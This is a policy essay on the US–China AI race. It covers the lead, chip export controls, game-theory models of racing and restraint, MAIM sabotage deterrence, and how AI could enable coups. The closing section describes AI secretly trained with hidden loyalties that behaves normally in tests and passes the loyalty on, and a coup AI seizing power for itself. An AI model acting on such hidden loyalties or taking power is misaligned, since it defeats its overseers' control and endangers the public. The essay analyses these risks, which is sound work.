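These percentages don't measure the lead in months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Anthropic estimates a lead of at least several months. Both figures are far short of the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. The scores cover only released models, so the true gap could be larger if American companies are holding back stronger ones.

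The premise that China can compete has held up fairly well. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China, so obstructing one Chinese developer would leave many others. But Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI, has begun to favour the Americans. If so, the American lead may grow without new policy.

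### Chips, copying and the November rule

Earlier export controls left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre in another country. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 aims to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

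The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access. This is weak evidence, and the rule is only weeks old. Still, if a leading Chinese developer depends that heavily on rented American chips, Amodei was closer to the truth about chips than Aschenbrenner. The rule doesn't affect chips already in China or chips made there.

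Chinese developers have other ways to benefit from American work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and would be relatively easy to fix.

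The distinction between copying and homegrown progress matters to anyone who wants to use a lead to slow down. If American companies stopped improving their models for six months, Chinese developers could go on learning from the models already on sale. Copying might bring them close to the American level, but they would need homegrown progress to go far past it. The leader could therefore protect its lead during a slowdown by making copying harder or by keeping its best models private. But Qi observes that such measures push Chinese developers to rely more on their own data, chips and training methods. Over several years that might make them more independent, which fits Amodei's view that denial can gain only a few years.

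### Could a lead of months pay for safety?

If China is nine months behind, a six-month delay would leave the United States three months ahead, which is close to the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner regards as no margin at all. He also wants very high confidence in alignment before each large step up in capability, which could require more than one delay, and a second six-month delay would put China ahead.

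This subtraction may mislead, though. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Being nine months behind means that China's best models today match American models from nine months ago, not that China needs nine months to match today's. If its developers progress half as fast as the Americans did, they need 18 months. If they can copy most of the way, they may need only four. A nine-month lead could therefore allow more than a year of caution or almost none.

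A single company can't use a national lead to slow down for safety, because its American rivals would probably overtake it before foreign ones did. On the scores that Qi reports, OpenAI and Google are each only three points behind Anthropic, at 62. The United States can use its lead for safety only if law or agreement slows all its developers together, so Amodei's call for slower progress needs legislation.

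Many people in American politics don't want to give up any of the lead by slowing down. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that Amodei's proposal would help China, and Bessent refuses to pause for the same reason. If that attitude prevails, Aschenbrenner's safety argument fails even with a two-year lead, because the leader would never use any of it to slow down. Supporting export controls doesn't require supporting a race, however. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports the controls in a review of *The Adolescence of Technology* but objects to Amodei's adversarial framing and commitment to racing.

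If alignment is easy, a lead of several months would be more than enough time to align the AI, since doing so would require little or no delay. The lead probably wouldn't be enough for military dominance unless AI progress became extremely fast. It would mainly help democracies avoid falling behind, which they could do without seeking supremacy.

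## Whether rivals gain more from racing or from mutual restraint

A country that only wants to avoid falling behind doesn't have to win a race if its rival will hold back too. Bessent's remark that China won't pause assumes that mutual restraint is impossible. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that assumption is reasonable.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

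*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the prisoner's dilemma to two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. If AI competition works like this, countries cannot rely on each other's promises to stop racing, because each would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

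In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather have half a stag than a rabbit, so a hunter who trusts the other hunts the stag, and one who doesn't goes after a rabbit. Two countries in this position race only because each fears that the other is racing.

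Some of the people running AI companies describe a trust dilemma, in which each company would prefer to stop if the others did. People often call AI competition a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would want to carry on even then, as the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support stopping for a while, provided that all his competitors were certain to stop as well. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. However, it is easy to promise to stop on a condition that nobody expects to be met.

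### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, which some Americans want to imitate for AI. Katzke and Futerman borrow two assumptions from supporters of racing and argue that these same assumptions make racing a mistake:

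- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, military power would have to leap forward suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress.
- States are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about their own survival.

If both are true, a racing state has to get past three barriers.

One risk of racing is war. A nuclear-armed rival would see a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of this. The rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the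 rival might expect to win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. Weak security would let the rival steal the research and erase the leader's lead, but strong security would give the rival more reason to attack.

Another barrier is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and more harmful. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to check whether existing methods of control still worked.

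The last barrier is concentrated power. The few people directing such an AI could overpower their own country as well as others, so an American victory might end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer restraint if they could verify that the other side was complying. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (These last two numbers seem to be swapped in their table, but this reading fits their text.) With these scores, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even fairly unreliable inspections could be enough.

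But these payoffs assume much of what they are meant to support. A lone winner scores only 2 because Katzke and Futerman have concluded that winning would probably be a disaster. Another of their examples favors racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would stop only if an agreement brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 percent. If alignment were easy and the American risk were only 1 percent, the agreement would have to bring that chance below 1 percent, leaving aside the risk of war.

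Easy alignment removes only one reason not to race, the risk of losing control of the AI. It might even increase the risk of war, because a rival has more to fear from an American superintelligence that works. The prospect of concentrated power deters only governments that object to it, so the case for restraint based on national self-interest would rest mostly on the risk of war. The strategy comparison co-written by Katzke sometimes favours a bid for supremacy, but only if the bid would probably not start a war.

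### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values winning at 10, mutual restraint at 6, being overtaken at 0 and a catastrophe at −20. The catastrophe harms both countries, whichever of them causes it. If one country races while the other holds back, it causes a catastrophe with chance c and otherwise wins. On average it gets

10 × (1 − c) − 20 × c = 10 − 30c

This is more than 6 only if c is below about 13 percent.

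The table adds the cases where the other country also races, assuming that two racing countries are equally likely to win and that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether one or both race.

| | Misalignment 20%, war 5% | Misalignment 1%, war 5% | Misalignment 1%, war 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 25% | 6% | 16% |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race alone | 2.5 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Both race | −1.25 | 3.5 | 1 |
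| Hold back alone | −5 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| Kind of game | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |

If the risk of misalignment is 20 percent, neither country wants to race while its rival holds back. If that risk falls to 1 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the risk of war then rises to 15 percent, each country is again better off holding back when its rival does.

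The middle column implies that solving alignment makes two countries that trust each other worse off, unless something else holds them back. They get 6 each when alignment is hard, because fear keeps them to their agreement, but they race and get 3.5 each when it is easy. If they distrust each other and will race anyway, solving alignment raises their payoffs from −1.25 to 3.5 each.

Easy alignment also makes restraint more fragile in the right-hand column, where it survives. A country can never be sure what its rival is doing. When the total risk is 25 percent, it should hold back if it is at least 52 percent confident that the rival is doing so too. At 16 percent, it needs to be 84 percent confident, because it loses only 0.8 points by racing against a restrained rival but 4.2 by holding back against one that races.

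The fear of being overtaken affects the kind of game less than one might expect, a point the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes with a similar model. If being overtaken scored −10 instead of 0, the risk would still have to be below 13 percent for racing alone to beat mutual restraint, because a country that races alone can't be overtaken. But the confidence needed in the right-hand column would rise from 84 to 91 percent.

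The severity of the catastrophe matters much more. In the post, mutual restraint scores zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable once the probability of disaster reaches 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. The worked example's score of −20 is mild for human extinction. At −200, the 13 percent limit falls to about 2 percent, and restraint is the better choice even in the middle column. But easy alignment removes the catastrophe most likely to kill everyone. A limited war over data centres might score only −5, which would raise the limit to 27 percent. A 15 percent risk of war would then not be enough to stop the race.

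### Unequal rivals and slower development

The worked example treats the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead model one country as ahead and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. (Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) Besides trust dilemmas and races that neither side will leave, they find cases where both sides would pause whatever the other did, and cases where the leader pauses but the follower doesn't. A leader who will probably win anyway gains little by rushing, while the follower may have no other way to catch up.

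Their formulas also show that the stability of restraint depends heavily on the risk of losing control. In a winner-takes-all race between equals whose outcome is fairly predictable, restraint is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If racing gave the same gain in speed with only a 1 percent risk, losing control would have to be about 38 times as bad as winning is good for restraint to be stable.

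In the RAND model, two countries both continue towards artificial general intelligence, and restraint means keeping a normal pace instead of a faster one that neglects safety. A country gains by speeding up if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place, is greater than the shared harm from the added danger. Suppose speeding up raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 percent, first place is worth 10 and second place is worth 5. The gain is then 1, so any shared harm above 1 makes a mutual slowdown stable. Abraham and colleagues include misuse and great-power conflict in that harm, so easy alignment removes only part of it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment or proliferation could create the conditions for cooperation.

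When countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds in Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint is easiest to sustain while success is still far off, because each country would lose many years of ordinary benefits from AI if the agreement broke down. These benefits count for less as success approaches, so an agreement may be hardest to sustain when the systems are most powerful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research. Both companies race if the risk is low, and the leader stops to let safety research catch up if the risk is high. At intermediate levels, either pattern can last. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because it shortens the leader's wait.

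Easy alignment therefore favors either racing or restraint, depending on what makes it easy. If getting ahead of the safety research was never very dangerous, companies have little reason to hold back. If it is dangerous but researchers catch up quickly, short pauses delay companies little, and rivals may agree to them.

### Racing to the Precipice

The models so far are mostly about whether rivals will race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful they will be once they do. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

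A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, even its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is that its AI is more likely to fail if it wins, which happens one time in n. These effects balance when

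s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if μ is at least e × n. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

In this model, full safety always costs one point of score. Only the size of that cost relative to the range of capability matters, so making safety four times cheaper has the same effect as making μ four times larger. For two teams with full enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

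| Cost of full safety, relative to the range of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| A quarter | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When safety precautions slow development only slightly, racing is much less dangerous, because teams gain little speed by skipping them. But danger can remain if teams know they are almost level, because even a small gain in speed could decide who wins, and each will be tempted to skip precautions. More information about where teams stand therefore makes the race more dangerous in most cases, since teams without it can't tell whether skipping precautions would help.

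If known methods kept AI under control without any drawbacks, nobody would have a reason to skip them, and disasters from loss of control would disappear. The model leaves out war, which could still happen, and the option of not racing. Easy alignment therefore makes a race less likely to end in loss of control, but in the worked example it is also the reason the countries race.

### Leaders who want to win

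Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on states putting survival first, but their leaders may have other priorities. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model ignores this. An American president, for example, faces an election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term interests.

If a leader in the worked example values victory at 16 instead of 10, because of the glory or the power at home it would bring, a lone bid beats mutual restraint at any risk below 28 percent. This leader would race in all three columns of the table, including the one where alignment is hard. Concentrated power, though dangerous, might even be part of why this leader wants to win.

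Leaders might also hope to live much longer. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* wrote that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author replied that government leaders don't think this way yet, though the heads of AI companies might.

Voters could push leaders towards restraint. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also point to open letters, summits and new safety institutes since 2023 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control. This evidence shows that people are worried, but it only weakly suggests that a government would give up an advantage. Proof that alignment was easy would also calm much of this worry.

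*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes a bleaker view, concluding that even leaders who fear catastrophe will race, however large the catastrophe would be. The worked example gives the same answer if a country is certain that its rival will race. The catastrophe may then happen whatever the country does, so its size doesn't affect the choice, and racing at least offers a chance of winning. This is compatible with the view of Katzke and Futerman, who agree that states race when they expect others to. Whether states race then depends on whether each side can find out what the other is doing.

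### Checking on a rival

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, at length. Ash thinks an agreement would fail because a country would lose outright if its rival secretly built an aligned superintelligence, whereas it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Ash also considers a treaty nearly impossible to enforce. Easy alignment strengthens the first objection because it makes a secret project much more likely to work.

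Katzke and Futerman accept that most arms control fails over inspection. They draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal too many other military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not yet widely used in the economy and the armed forces, but AI in general meets neither condition.

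But Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would pass these tests. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy can depend on superintelligence before it exists. States could protect their secrets by keeping the computers that train frontier models away from those that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips would provide further evidence of compliance. They also expect trust to grow as each side sees the other keep the agreement, so inspections would matter most at the start.

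This case looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence sell models to millions of customers, and those models are steps towards it. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that inspection would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

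Restraint depends on how quickly companies learn what their rivals are doing, as well as how accurately. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models for a while before releasing them, since a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can't start again. Slow news can then keep both companies racing forever, because neither expects the other to notice its stop in time. Faster news usually helps, but if the companies only partly trust each other, it can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped.

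Inspections could sustain an agreement even in the middle column of the worked example, where alignment is easy, war is unlikely and the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the agreement is worth 6 to a country. Cheating is worth 8.2 if nobody notices, but only 3.5 if inspectors catch it early enough for the rival to draw level, because the two countries are then in an even race. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice if the chance of being caught in time is above 47 percent, though catching even half of all cheats in time might be difficult. No inspection would deter the leader who values victory at 16, because even an open race would be worth 6.3 to that leader, more than the agreement.

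The inspections that make a treaty possible, such as counting chips and testing models, would also show each country how close its rival was. If the treaty then collapsed, the two would start racing with knowledge of each other's progress, which Armstrong and colleagues found makes a race more dangerous. Easy alignment makes a collapse more likely, but also less dangerous, because making AI safe would take less effort.

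Nobody can yet carry out such inspections reliably. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to make them possible. The signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Katzke and Futerman think a lack of political will is a bigger obstacle than technology, and easy alignment would probably weaken governments' will.

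## Whether a bid for dominance would provoke an attack

A government that can't inspect its rival's AI projects, or doesn't trust the inspections, can still try to stop those projects by force. The worked example used a 5 or 15 percent risk of war. Easy alignment may well increase that risk.

### Why reliable AI is more threatening to a rival

Few governments would entrust their defence to an AI that might turn on them. If they can trust it, they will use it more, and their enemies will have more to fear.

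*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a rival's superintelligence threatens a country in two ways, because the rival might lose control of it or might use it against the country. Easy alignment removes the first threat but makes the second more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China gives an American project a 30 percent chance of escaping control, a 50 percent chance of making the United States dominant and a 20 percent chance of coming to nothing. If alignment turns out to be easy, the 30 percent is added to the chance of American dominance. China's total chance of a terrible outcome is still 80 percent, though losing its independence is less bad than extinction. For the American government, the risk of disaster has fallen from 30 percent to zero, so it has much less reason to stop.

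The most serious threat would be to nuclear deterrence. Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence might find a rival's missile submarines or stop its missiles in flight.

This fear could lead to war even if it were mistaken. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state worried about a first strike may be quick to use its own weapons in a crisis. Weaker states that are losing ground might also let AI decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Easy alignment would make this more tempting, but an AI that follows its orders perfectly will still launch on a false alarm if it has been ordered to trust the radar.

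### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors think this fear could also prevent a race. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It has four steps:

1. Each country spies on its rivals' AI projects.
2. One of them detects a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without people.
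3. It threatens the project and, if the work continues, sabotages it. It might start with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and eventually to missile strikes on data centres. The last resort is to attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.
4. Because every country expects this, none of them makes the bid.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but MAIM works by attacking first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

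MAIM is partly a prediction that great powers will behave this way whether or not anyone plans it, and partly a recommendation to make such behaviour safer. Governments could discuss in advance what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and perhaps share off-switches for dangerous projects.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each:

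- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17 percent chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down.

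Easy alignment probably makes the third claim less likely. Delaney notes that an American government could present backing down as its own decision, made because of safety worries. If everybody knew alignment was easy, nobody would believe this, and backing down would mean openly giving in to a threat. If the chance of backing down fell from 60 to 40 percent, MAIM's chance of working would fall from 25 to 17 percent, and its chance of producing a confrontation would rise from 17 to 25 percent.

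### Seeing a bid and knowing when to act

Critics doubt that a country could recognise a bid for dominance in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, argues that a rival who waits until AI research is fully automated before acting has waited about as long as it can. Developers also automate their work gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross a line. Rendall and colleagues think this process may already be in its early stages, because AI engineering now relies so heavily on coding agents. Yet according to Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think a decisive moment is near.

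Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The comparison with the power grid is imperfect, because a laboratory can automate another tenth of its research without anyone outside knowing, whereas everyone notices a blackout.

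In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways spies could misjudge a rival's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers, partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms, which are harder to see than data centres. Each country might also spread false information about its progress.

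Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a government committed to sabotage may act on a mistaken warning that a more patient government would check again.

### Whether sabotage would work

AI development is vulnerable today. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

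But damaging a project is easier than stopping it. Abecassis notes that developers can return to an earlier version of a model if someone interferes with its training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. Mazarr, who works at RAND, thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

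How much a delay helps the attacker depends on what it fears. If it fears runaway AI, a delay only postpones the disaster unless someone uses the time well. If alignment is easy and it fears domination, it may only need to keep its rival's lead small. An attack that set the Americans back six months would erase most of a nine-month lead. But China would then look as if it were trying to win, and Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacks American projects while racing ahead with its own.

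Developers could make attacks harder by spreading their work over many sites or moving it into protected buildings. This would take time and money, and a rival could threaten to attack an underground data centre before it was finished. These defences could also make the rival's remaining options more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

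MAIM would be even weaker if progress came mostly from software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better methods let developers do three times as much with the same chips every year. An attack that destroyed two thirds of a country's chips would set it back by one year. If the methods improved tenfold a year, the same attack would set it back by less than six months, and if they improved a hundredfold, by less than three. The real delay would be longer, because researchers also need chips to find better methods. Still, the faster AI was improving, the less sabotage would delay it. A project that needed few chips would also be much harder to find.

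Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually help verify what smaller or more scattered projects are doing. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train frontier models. Spies could detect these activities more easily, and an attacker would have more time to act. But a line there would also block many harmless uses of AI, which would be hard to justify if everyone knew that alignment was easy.

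### Keeping a limited attack limited

In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think such threats could deter China from sabotaging American projects at all. A missile strike would be even more dangerous because, according to Delaney, China doesn't seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear before they hit.

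Starting with small attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and shows that the threats are serious. Mazarr thinks MAIM would still create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or limit its speed.

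Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, warn that protecting AI projects against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation. The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many uneven steps, whose military benefits will often take years to appear. If that is right, no country will suddenly be able to disarm another, and protected data centres are not much of a threat. But if a sudden leap is possible, the same protection could let a country finish a bid for dominance. Mazarr accepts that a government that expects a leap may attack even if none is coming.

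### Whether a large lead deters attack

Some people think the leader can avoid an attack by being strong enough. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hides its progress, protects its data centres and commits in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed thresholds. Mazarr adds that a country that got superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack.

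However, a large lead can protect a country only once it has one. While the lead is growing, the rival has a reason to attack early because it can see that its chances will get worse. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage has led to preventive wars in the past. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether a country might instead start a war to secure the advantages of AI for itself.

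Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. An American lead would also have to deter countries other than China. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which is weak in AI, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

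Toby Ord doubts that disarming a rival is strategically viable. The need for near-perfect success supports his doubt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 300 warheads and its enemy can disable each one with 99 percent reliability. On average three would survive, and there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did. To have a 90 percent chance of disabling them all, the enemy would need to be more than 99.96 percent reliable against each warhead.

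Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of usable warheads, partly because countries can isolate their launch systems from outside networks. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. AI might also help countries make their own weapons harder to find.

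This arithmetic assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, but a single flaw in the launch system might disable all of them at once. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But the attacker would be guessing too, since it could not rehearse the whole attack, and it could lose several cities if it made one mistake. So Ord is probably right for any government that cares about its own population, at least until superintelligence can do things that nobody can now foresee. A bid for dominance could still provoke an attack, because the rival can't be sure that the bid would fail.

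### What a leading country should do if alignment is easy

A delay forced by a rival might save everyone if alignment is hard, but if alignment is easy, the main question is how much better the leader expects a future it dominates to be than one it shares. Suppose the American government values dominance at 100, a shared future at 80 and nuclear war at zero. If sharing carries no risk of nuclear war, a bid for dominance is worthwhile only if its own risk is below 20 percent. If the government values a shared future at 95, the limit falls to 5 percent. People in other countries would face the same war without gaining from American dominance, so their limit would be lower still.

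A secret, rapid bid looks worst, because rivals who discover it will assume they have little time. A slower, visible bid would cause less panic, but if it still aimed at disarming China, it would also give China more time to prepare an attack. Going slowly helps most if the leader also limits its aims, for example by keeping a modest lead and promising not to interfere with its rivals' nuclear forces.

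Easy alignment might make such promises more believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. If alignment were easy, developers could probably get the AI to follow these instructions. China would still need proof that the United States had no other AI without them, and Delaney doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself this way.

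Shared development would remove the gap that causes the fear. Several countries could put most of their frontier computing in a few joint facilities that any member could shut down. If each of five members had a 2 percent chance a year of shutting them down by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 10 percent a year. That would be a nuisance, but far less dangerous than a mistaken missile strike. It would be harder to make sure that no member had a secret project, especially if software progress made small projects powerful.

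Until countries can check for secret projects, the leader's safest choice is probably to keep its lead too small to threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent and to let rivals see that the lead is small. If Ord is right about disarming a rival, the leader gives up little by doing this.

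## Whether winning would keep the winner democratic

Even if a country won dominance without a war, its victory would protect democracy only if the country stayed democratic. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want democracies to lead because they fear an authoritarian winner. Katzke and Futerman reply that the few people directing a superintelligence could overpower their own country as well as its rivals.

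### People who can refuse

No ruler can seize a country alone. A president who wanted to cancel an election would need soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out the decrees and engineers to cut off the opposition's communications. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned to storm the Russian parliament. KGB commandos refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within days.

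A few refusals can be enough to stop a plot to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot needs 200 people and that each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. The plot then has less than a 2 percent chance of staying secret. If obedient AI replaces all but ten of those people, that chance rises to 82 percent.

One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that a misaligned AI used in a coup could take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it with seizing power and could not easily have people oversee it. That risk ought to deter a careful plotter today, but easy alignment would remove it. The commenter adds that if AI took over a country on someone's orders and then handed it over to that person, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

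### Three ways to seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make such a coup more likely:

- AI loyal to a few leaders. If an army replaces soldiers with machines that obey whoever is at the top, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. The army would not have to be fully automated, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it.
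- Hidden loyalties. Someone who helps to build an AI could secretly train it to serve them. It would behave normally in tests and act only when it had the chance. If that AI then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- Exclusive access. A small group might have AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

Easy alignment makes the first of these risks worse, because AI systems would obey more reliably. It could also make hidden loyalties easier to plant, although better tools for inspecting models might make them easier to find. Exclusive access has little to do with alignment.

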